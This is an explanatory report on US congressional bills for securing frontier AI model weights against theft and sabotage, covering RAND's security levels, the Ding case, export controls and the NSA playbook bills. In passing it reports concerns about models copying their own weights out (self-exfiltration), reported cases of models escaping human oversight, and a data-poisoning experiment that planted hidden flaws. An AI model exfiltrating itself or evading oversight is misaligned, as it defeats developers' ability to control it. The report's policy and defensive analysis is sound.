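# Congressional bills on security standards for frontier AI model weights

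## What are model weights, and what does US law already say about protecting them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long series of multiplications and additions that use these weights. Training starts with weights close to random and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Everything the finished model can do, from writing software to explaining a protein, depends on the weights. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or modify the model.

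Since April 2024, members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to stop thieves from copying the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their time). Some proposals would have a federal agency write security advice. Others would impose binding standards, or have developers write their own rules and submit to audits. Existing federal law punishes people who steal weights, and for a while it restricted, on paper, where owners could send them. It does not appear to require companies to secure the weights they hold.

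### What a thief gets

Weights attract more attention than a developer's other secrets because they cost far more to create than to use. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These models and prices are long out of date, but the imbalance is why a single stolen copy matters so much.

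A rival who wants to reproduce a frontier model legitimately needs the data, the computing power for training and the techniques the developer's researchers have accumulated. A thief who has the weights needs none of these. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, found that the thief needs only two other things: enough computing power to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The second requirement is a weak barrier, because an engineer can memorise the architecture and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer then loses its usual controls, because it cannot monitor what the thief does with the model or close the thief's account.

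RAND also thought weights were easier to defend than most of what surrounds them. A frontier model's files take up terabytes, so copying them in bulk is slow and defenders have a chance to notice. Many employees need to know the architecture, but few need to read the full set of weights, so a company can put the weights behind interfaces that let staff use the model without copying it. The company cannot easily disconnect the model from the internet, however, because paying customers expect access at any hour and the machines that serve them have to hold the weights.

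Theft of this kind cannot be undone. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft before the thief has made more copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Developers also permanently lose control of weights when they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. For that reason, RAND saw no value in guarding individual copies of a model that anyone can download.

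The same RAND report is the usual standard for measuring weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and identified 38 distinct ways to get at weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined five matching security levels. A developer at level 1 can fend off amateurs. Level 2 should hold against professional criminals who pick easy targets, and level 3 against crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and level 5 to withstand those same agencies when the developer is their top priority. The benchmarks were preliminary and reflect expert opinion in 2024. Companies' positions on the scale are mostly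 guesswork. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and added that none of this was public.

### Trade-secret law and the Ding case

Weights almost certainly qualify as trade secrets. The U.S. Code (2021) applies the term to technical and scientific information in any form, including programs and codes, if the information has economic value because others do not know it and the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

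The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) compares two federal crimes based on that definition. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of title 18, covers secrets that relate to a product in interstate or foreign commerce. The thief must know that the taking will injure the owner and benefit someone else. Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires that the offender intend or know that the crime will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, according to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021). Each count of espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with up to 10 years and $250,000 for each count of trade secret theft.

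Neither crime puts a duty on the owner. A developer that fails to take reasonable measures loses the statute's protection, but it commits no offence and pays no penalty.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, gives some idea of how these laws apply to AI secrets. Ding joined Google in May 2019 and, prosecutors said, began taking files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. The files described the hardware and software platform that let Google's data centres train large AI models, and some contained chip blueprints. News accounts don't list model weights among the files, so the case concerns the technology used to build a frontier model and is only an analogy for the theft of the model itself.

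Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, for stealing what the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called thousands of pages of confidential information. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He left the seven trade-secret counts in place. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

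On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term exceeded the zero to six months that the sentencing guidelines recommended. Chhabria thought that range too lenient for the gravity of the crime (Rosen, 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*).

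Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Five Chinese entities were sanctioned, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions can reach foreigners whom US marshals cannot arrest, and Congress passed the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for that purpose. The State Department first used the act in February 2026, in an unrelated case against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

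Ding was in many ways easy to prosecute because he was an employee, he was within reach of a US court, and he had transferred the files from his employer's systems to his own accounts. Even with these advantages, prosecutors could not prove the link to a foreign government, and the case took two and a half years from first indictment to sentence. They would have none of these advantages against a state hacking unit working from abroad. If the stolen files were weights, any harm from the copy would begin long before a conviction.

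Developers have a commercial motive to protect assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it is reasonable to object that they hardly need a law telling them to. RAND accepts that this motive exists and always has, but worries that it covers only the company's own losses. If someone used a stolen model to attack a power grid, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the developer's security budget. Supporters of binding standards and people who would leave security to the companies disagree largely about how much weight to give that possibility.

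### Export controls

Export controls regulate the transfer of a technology. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, and a company may need a licence to send one abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the weights of the most advanced models to that list through its AI Diffusion Rule.

The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies that if they helped a customer headquartered outside a list of favoured countries train a covered model, they should ask whether the customer meant to export it. The rule also set security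 conditions for storing the most advanced US weights abroad. Those conditions were about as close as federal regulation has come to telling developers how to guard their weights, and they did not apply to weights kept in the United States.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The control stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced, for the next eighteen months. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, held in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce formally ended the control on November 19, 2026, with a new rule that deleted the entry for model weights, according to Morrison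 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most of that rule concerns advanced chips and who may use them remotely.

Even if fully enforced, an export licence requirement would have been poorly suited to preventing theft, because it binds owners who want to export something, and a thief would not apply for a licence.

### Is there any duty to secure weights?

No federal statute in force in early December 2026 appears to require developers to secure their model weights. The closest are two provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence bill that became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys, with the stated aim of reducing the department's own risk from using AI. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety,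 Innovation, and China Decoupling* that these standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts, so they can bind only developers that sell to the Pentagon. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write voluntary guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by nation-states.

Federal law on sharing information about cyberattacks is no stricter. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a voluntary channel between companies and the government, but it expired on January 30, 2026. Congress was still considering its renewal in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). States have acted separately, starting with California's SB 53.

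### How a proposal becomes law, and which agencies would carry it out

Some proposals never become bills, although news coverage tends to call them all bills. A senators' framework describes what its signers would like a law to do, but it contains no statutory text and has no standing in Congress. A discussion draft has statutory text, but its sponsors have released it for comment and not yet filed it. Once a member files the text, it becomes an introduced bill, with a number that begins with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate, and goes to a committee, where most bills stay. A reported bill is one that the committee has approved, often with changes, and sent to the full chamber. It has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

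Congress can also pass AI provisions as part of the annual defence authorization act, which in recent years has included the intelligence authorization act. The latest act runs to 1,259 pages. A provision included in this package can become law without a vote of its own. Kraus notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened this way. However, provisions in early versions can be removed before the act passes. One version of the 2026 act defined artificial general intelligence, but the final law did not include the definition.

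The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, under new numbers.

Four parts of the government recur in the proposals. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers electronic intelligence and protects national security systems. Its AI Security Center works on defending AI systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian agency for cyber defence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, most of them voluntary for private companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The Commerce Department oversees NIST and administers export controls.

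The main proposals of 2024 and 2025 appeared in this order:

- April 2024: a framework from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King
- December 2024: the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616
- June 2025: the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, H.R. 3919
- September 2025: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938
- November 2025: S. 3202
- December 2025: section 6601 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted

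## What would the 2024 Senate proposals have required of AI developers?

In April 2024, four senators proposed requiring developers to get a federal licence before releasing the most capable AI models and to follow cybersecurity standards while building them. In December they dropped the licence requirement and put most of the rest into a bill, S. 5616, which would have legally required developers to protect model weights. The bill left it almost entirely to CISA to decide what developers would have to do, and set no deadline for CISA to act.

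### The April 2024 framework

Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wrote the framework, which takes up the last two pages of a letter to the leaders of the Senate's work on AI (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The senators acknowledged concerns about disinformation, fraud, bias and jobs, but left those to other legislation. Their framework deals only with the "extreme risks" that someone will use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

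The senators relied mostly on official warnings, testimony and early research. For example, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told a Senate committee in September 2023 that a small group working in secret with powerful AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried about a single tool that would gather it for people with no expertise.

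President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, already required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. The senators wanted to replace it with a permanent law. A president can cancel an executive order, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025. The senators borrowed the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations, which they expected only future models to exceed.

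The framework has controls at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases or heavy use to an oversight body. They would also check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
- **Development.** Developers would notify the oversight body before they began training a frontier model. They would build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards "to ensure models are not leaked prematurely or stolen".
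- **Deployment.** Developers would submit a finished model for evaluation and obtain a licence before releasing it. The licence would also settle how widely they could share it. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use.

The security duty takes up half a sentence, but the licences depend on it, because a rule that only vetted customers may use a model achieves little if someone steals the weights and posts them online. Developers use fine-tuning, a round of additional training, to make models refuse dangerous requests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, noted in its comments on the framework that anyone who holds the weights can undo this training quickly and cheaply. The refusals would therefore offer little protection once a model was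 stolen.

The framework did not settle who would write the cybersecurity standards or what they would contain. It also did not firmly require reporting, stating that developers "could be required" to tell the oversight body what they had done.

The senators also left open which body that would be. One option was a committee of several agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Another was the Commerce Department, which already had NIST and the export-control bureau. A third was the Energy Department, because it oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information. Congress could also create a new agency. Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted AI scientists and engineers to work there alongside specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear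 and cyber security.

### Responses to the framework

The senators invited comments until May 17, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Some early criticism concerned the choice of overseer. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, New York University professor Nicholas Reese objected that Commerce and NIST were not oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. He thought a new agency would be "an extreme step" that added a layer of approval for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and he preferred an existing Homeland Security office that counters weapons of mass destruction. He also expected trouble defining which kinds of AI the rules would cover.

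Other critics worried about foreign competition. Jon Clay of the cybersecurity firm Trend Micro told PYMNTS that other countries were probably moving quickly and that the US should not restrict its own development. The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity had opposed AI licences a year earlier, after a Senate hearing in May 2023. Its *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued that compliance costs would hinder competition and help China close the gap.

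The competition argument is stronger against licences than against security standards. A licence can delay a release while a rival catches up. Security standards also cost money and may slow researchers down, but they help stop a rival from closing much of the gap by copying the weights. Neither Reese nor Clay objected to the cybersecurity duty.

MIRI asked the senators to strengthen that duty by requiring outside security audits, so that developers would not be "grading their own homework". It also wanted the standards to cover self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a less secure place. MIRI thought the models of 2024 probably could not do this. But the specialised infrastructure needed to prevent it can be expensive and slow to build, so MIRI thought the standards should get stricter well before anyone measured the danger directly.

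### What the bill would have set up

Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) on December 19, 2024. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience.

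Eight agencies, among them the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The Under Secretary could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules, and the staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill authorised $50 million for this, but an authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money separately.

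Some duties fell on companies other than developers. Owners of the largest data centres would have to give the office their names and locations. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to follow "know-your-customer" standards for foreign customers, collecting details such as the customer's name, the place of use and a company's real owners.

Developers would have had to follow the cybersecurity standards and standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Before releasing a model, they would also have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The evaluation would have measured how much the model raised chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks compared with what a person could do without a frontier model. The Under Secretary could then have opened a review and forbidden the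 release at the end of it. The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test" and likened the process to a CFIUS review, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan.

A review would also have covered weight security, because the Under Secretary would have had to ensure that the developer was meeting every other requirement of the act. But the Under Secretary could have chosen not to open a review. A check just before release would also have come late for weights that may have been stored on the developer's servers for months.

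### The duty to secure weights

Section 7 of S. 5616 directs the head of CISA, in coordination with the NSA, NIST and the new Under Secretary, to "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards for frontier developers. The standards must safeguard model weights "and other sensitive information", a phrase the bill does not define.

The word "identify" means that CISA could have adopted existing standards. The section would also have allowed it to draw on best practices from joint cybersecurity bulletins. CISA could therefore have made voluntary published advice compulsory for frontier developers.

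Under section 8(c) of the bill, a developer "shall implement" the standards and report to the Under Secretary on how it has done so. A developer that failed to comply would have faced daily fines. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the sponsors apparently meant the duty to begin well before release.

The bill would have allowed the Office to verify what developers reported, but would not have required it to. Section 5(a)(2) requires the Under Secretary to set up procedures for the developers' reports, and these "may also include ways for the Office to verify such implementation". The Office could have sent inspectors or relied on the reports alone. The bill does not include the mandatory outside security audits that MIRI had asked for.

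The bill would also have split the work between two departments. CISA, in Homeland Security, would have written the standards, and the Commerce office would have received the reports and done any checking. The cybersecurity experts on the office's staff might have made this workable. The reports would have been worth stealing, since a description of how a company guards its weights is useful to anyone planning to take them. The bill would have required the Under Secretary to set up procedures to protect any proprietary or sensitive information that companies sent in.

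The larger gap is that section 7 does not specify which attackers the standards should protect against. In the release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the sponsors promised protection from "cyber breaches and intellectual property theft." MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described provisions against cyberattacks by foreign adversaries. Section 7 contains neither description. CISA could have satisfied it with standards for level 2 on RAND's scale, meant to protect against ordinary criminals, or demanded level 5, meant to protect against the most capable states. That choice would have greatly affected developers' costs and a foreign intelligence service's chances of stealing model weights.

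Keeping technical detail out of a statute makes sense because attackers improve, and an agency can usually revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law. The open wording would also have let CISA address models that copy themselves out of a developer's systems, as MIRI wanted. But Congress could have named the kind of attacker that developers had to withstand and still left the methods to CISA. Nothing in the section requires CISA to update the standards after writing them.

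### The timetable

Most of the bill's provisions had strict deadlines. If the president had signed it on January 1, 2025, the office would have had to exist by June 30, and most of its rules would have been due by January 1, 2026.

| Deadline | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 180 days after enactment | Commerce establishes the office |
| 1 year after enactment | The Under Secretary issues the know-your-customer and red-teaming standards, designs the evaluation, sets up reporting procedures and issues regulations for reviews |
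| 3 years after enactment, then at least every 2 years | The Under Secretary studies new and unforeseen AI risks and reports to Congress |
| 90 days after accepting a developer's notice | The Under Secretary completes any review, then has 5 days to notify the developer of the result |
| 90 days after a request | The Under Secretary completes a second review of a model whose release the office has forbidden |
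| 90 days | The Secretary of Commerce decides an appeal |
| None | CISA develops or identifies the cybersecurity standards |

The Under Secretary would have had a year to create procedures for reporting on the cybersecurity standards, but CISA would have had no deadline for writing them, so the procedures might have been due before the standards existed. Developers would have had no standards to implement until CISA wrote them.

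Section 8(e) would have let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for developers to implement the standards, for example within six months of publication, but not for CISA to publish them. It applies only to "the requirements under this section", which include the developers' duty. CISA's task is in section 7, and CISA belongs to a different department.

Congress would not necessarily have learned of a delay from the office's annual reports. The bill required the reports to include the number of pre-release reviews and their outcomes, but did not require comparable figures on security. The bill contains no explanation for the omission, which may have been an oversight, or the sponsors may have wanted to give CISA time.

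### What changed between April and December

The bill's most important change from the framework was to drop the licence. The framework would have barred a developer from releasing a frontier model until the government approved it, while the bill would have let a developer that had run the evaluation and given notice go ahead unless the Under Secretary forbade it. The bill does not expressly require the developer to wait out the 90 days, although later regulations might have. It also dropped the licence tiers and the duty to notify the government before training began.

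The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval", and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated the phrase, but it does not appear in the bill. The procedure does favour release, because the government has to act to stop one. Once a review is under way, however, the bill does not direct the Under Secretary to decide doubtful cases in the developer's favour, so a company contesting a refusal could not have relied on such a presumption.

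The sponsors chose to put Commerce in charge but borrowed from the other options. Their bill would have created a new office within the department, staffed partly with people from other agencies. It would also have given Commerce the legal powers that Reese complained it lacked. The bill did not follow his preference for Homeland Security, except that CISA, which is part of that department, would have written the cybersecurity standards.

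The bill's security duty is firmer than the framework's in most respects. The bill names the agency that must write the standards, and it provides that developers "shall" report, whereas under the framework the government "could" require them to. It also refers specifically to weights, while the framework refers to models. But the sponsors dropped the framework's only stated security goal, that models should not leak or be stolen.

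The bill kept the focus on weapons and added radiological risks to the original four (chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber). It would have barred the Under Secretary from requiring evaluations for any other risk. MIRI had mainly asked for tests of what models might do on their own initiative, and this limit would have ruled out most of them.

### Support for the bill, and its end

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, thought the bill would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". In the center's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), he praised the bill's 90-day limit on reviews and its tough penalties. He also praised a presumption of approval, which the bill's text does not contain. He described a team of 50 technical experts, but the bill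 uses that number only as a cap on hires outside the civil-service rules. His claim about cost is hard to assess because the cost to developers would have depended heavily on security standards that nobody had written.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill "a major step forward" and hoped it would lead to action in the next Congress. According to MacKenzie, Carson's organisation presented it as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. That description is generous, given the limit on evaluations. The provision that most clearly left room to address misalignment was the recurring study of unforeseen risks, which would have produced reports to Congress but imposed no duties on developers.

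Green-Lowe acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after the sponsors introduced the bill. The American Institute of Physics bill tracker records no action after the introduction (AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*), and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill as defunct (*Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*). Romney did not run for re-election and left the Senate when that Congress ended. His four cosponsors stayed, but nobody appears to have reintroduced the bill in the 119th Congress.

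In February 2026, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell planned to reintroduce a milder bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The bill would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary AI standards with industry.

The idea of letting the government stop a release came back in September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The negotiators were also considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

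On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged Senate leaders to have the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. They cited recent cases of models escaping human oversight and committing cybercrimes. Those cases make MIRI's request about self-exfiltration look less speculative than it did in 2024. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

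## What would the NSA playbook bills of 2025 have produced?

The NSA bills of 2025 put duties only on the NSA, which would have written security advice that frontier developers could use or ignore. S. 5616 would have required CISA to write security standards and developers to follow them. The House version of the NSA bills would also have had the NSA study whether some levels of security can be reached only if the government closely supervises AI development or does some of it itself, a question the 2024 proposals did not address.

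### What the playbook would cover

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or H.R. 3919, directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most advanced AI systems against theft by states and other well-funded attackers. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the bill on June 11, 2025, with three cosponsors. LaHood and cosponsor Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, led the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. The other two cosponsors, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, led the House select committee on China.

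The playbook would first identify weak points in AI data centres and at the companies able to build such systems. The NSA would concentrate on dangers that are more common or more serious in AI than in ordinary computer systems. The bill gives no examples, but the theft of model weights is an obvious one, because few other businesses have so much of their value in one set of files. Yusuf Mahmood's *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), testimony to the select committee on China, quotes the security chief of the AI developer Anthropic as spending almost half of the job thinking about protecting "that one file".

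The NSA would also identify which components or information would meaningfully help a thief build comparable systems. The bill lists models and their key parts, and "core insights" into how developers train, run and engineer them. The insights need a different kind of protection from the models. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that research secrets often take more work to exploit than stolen weights. But the secrets are harder to guard because so many engineers and researchers need them to do their jobs.

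A third part would set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyberattacks. The bill leaves these methods entirely to the NSA. Companies would get general guidelines and best practices in an unclassified document, and the NSA could put its detailed methods and intelligence assessments in a classified annex.

### When would security need the government?

Under the most unusual provisions, the NSA would have to identify the "levels of security, if any," that would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It would then analyse how the government would be involved. The wording suggests a graded scale like RAND's, although the bill does not mention one. The bill also does not define "substantial".

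The government could also help AI companies in ways that fall between overseeing their security work and doing it for them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity about which protections AI companies found hardest to put in place and where the government could help. The paper suggests sharing intelligence about attackers and giving developers access to the government's personnel vetting and penetration testing, in which friendly hackers try to break in. Congress could have learned from an NSA analysis whether this kind of help would be enough to stop the most capable states.

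At the far end of the range, the bill asks for a description of a "hypothetical initiative" to build advanced AI "in a highly secure governmental environment". The description would have to consider at least:

- cybersecurity protocols and protections for model weights
- controls on who has access
- defences against insiders, including personnel vetting and security clearances
- counterintelligence and measures against espionage
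- plans for emergencies

The bill would not have started or funded such a project. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence in 2024, as Mahmood recounts. The commission wanted the United States to get there first, whereas the House bill was meant to prevent theft and would have required only a plan.

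The case for studying the idea is that companies may be unable to protect their weights on their own. MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*, an endorsement of the House bill from Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites independent experts who think the US is years away from being able to protect weights against well-resourced state hackers. If they are right, better advice to companies would not be enough. A government facility could use powers that companies lack, such as granting security clearances.

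The project would face serious practical problems, and the bill's checklist omits most of them, including what the project would cost, who would own the models and whether company researchers would have to work inside the facility. Many of those researchers might not be allowed in. The government generally grants clearances only to US citizens, and Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China, though that does not establish their citizenship. The facility would also protect a commercial model only until its owner moved the weights out to serve customers, so the project would make more sense for models that only the government used, or for the months between training and release.

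Mahmood, who favours much stricter security, credits private competition for America's lead in AI. That is a reason to be wary of having the government take over AI development, even if doing so would make it more secure.

The words "if any" would also have allowed the NSA to conclude that no level of security needed substantial government involvement. Because the bill ties the hypothetical project to the levels the NSA identified, that conclusion might have excused the agency from describing the project. The sponsors also added a clause clarifying that this part of the playbook would not authorise regulation.

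### How the NSA would gather its material

The bill would have the NSA consult prominent developers and researchers it chooses. Staff would review industry documents on security, including the "preparedness frameworks" and "scaling policies" in which companies describe the safeguards they plan to adopt as their models become more capable. They would also interview experts, hold roundtables and visit the places where companies develop AI.

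All of this depends on companies cooperating, because the bill gives the NSA no power to demand documents or enter a building. The bill exempts the consultations from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and keep public records. Companies would probably speak more freely about their weaknesses in private, but outsiders would find it harder to tell how much the companies had shaped the advice.

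The NSA would also have to work with a federally funded research and development centre that has studied how to secure AI models from "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors". These centres are private organisations that do long-term research for the government. The bill does not name one, but its description points to RAND, and the sponsors probably had RAND's 2024 study of model weights in mind. Strictly, RAND is the parent of four such centres, three sponsored by the Defense Department and one by Homeland Security. The 2025 study by Mitch and colleagues came from a different part of RAND and was funded by philanthropic gifts and RAND's own income.

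Other organisations might have qualified. Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers* lists MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and one centre that the NSA sponsors, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. None of them has published a study of weight theft as well known as RAND's.

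The NSA would have to give the congressional intelligence committees a progress report, with an outline of the unfinished sections, within 90 days of enactment. The final report, including a public version, would be due within 270 days. That schedule was tight, given that Mitch and colleagues spent about three months on their interviews alone. The bill does not require any later updates, which is a weakness because attackers keep changing their methods.

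### The Senate version

Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (S. 3202; U.S. Congress, 2025) on November 19. It would have produced a different document from the House bill, although the two share much of their wording and press coverage presented the Senate bill as a companion.

| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 |
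|---|---|---|
| What the NSA writes | An "AI Security Playbook" | "Security guidance" |
| Where it looks for weaknesses | AI data centres and developers | AI systems and their supply chain, including training data |
| Main danger | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Government's role in secure development | Analysis required, with a hypothetical government project | Not covered |
| Company documents to review | Industry documents | Publicly available industry documents |
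| Research partners | A federally funded centre that has studied state-level threats | The same kind of centre, plus national laboratories and university-affiliated centres |
| Progress report | 90 days | 180 days |
| Final report | 270 days | 365 days |

Young and Kelly dropped the whole analysis of government involvement. Their announcement, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly), does not explain why. They may have wanted a narrower bill that was easier to pass, without a section that opponents could portray as a plan to nationalise AI.

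The Senate bill still keeps much of the House bill's checklist. The House bill lists protections for weights, personnel vetting and access controls as features of the hypothetical government project, while the Senate bill requires guidance for everyone that covers procedures to protect model weights, ways to vet staff, controls on network access, and measures against espionage. The Senate bill drops security clearances, presumably because companies cannot grant them. Its document would probably have been more useful to a company's security team, though members of Congress would have learned more from the House version about what companies could not do for themselves.

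Sabotage is an important addition because an attacker who cannot steal a model may still be able to damage it, for instance by planting text that ends up in the training data and gives the model a hidden flaw. Mahmood cites an October 2025 experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents did this to models with 13 billion parameters. The House bill defines the playbook's purpose as defence against theft, so the NSA would have had less reason to cover such attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation nonetheless cited the threat of sabotage when it endorsed that bill, pointing to research by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that cheap attacks could disable leading labs for months.

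The Senate bill also calls for ways to recover from an attack. Recovery matters more for sabotage than for theft, because a company can restore a damaged model from a clean copy.

S. 3202 would also have the NSA prepare classified material for briefing "service providers", a term it does not define. The term would probably cover cloud companies that store weights for developers. The NSA would consult other agencies as it saw fit, including CAISI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The House bill requires no such consultation.

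### Why the sponsors wanted it

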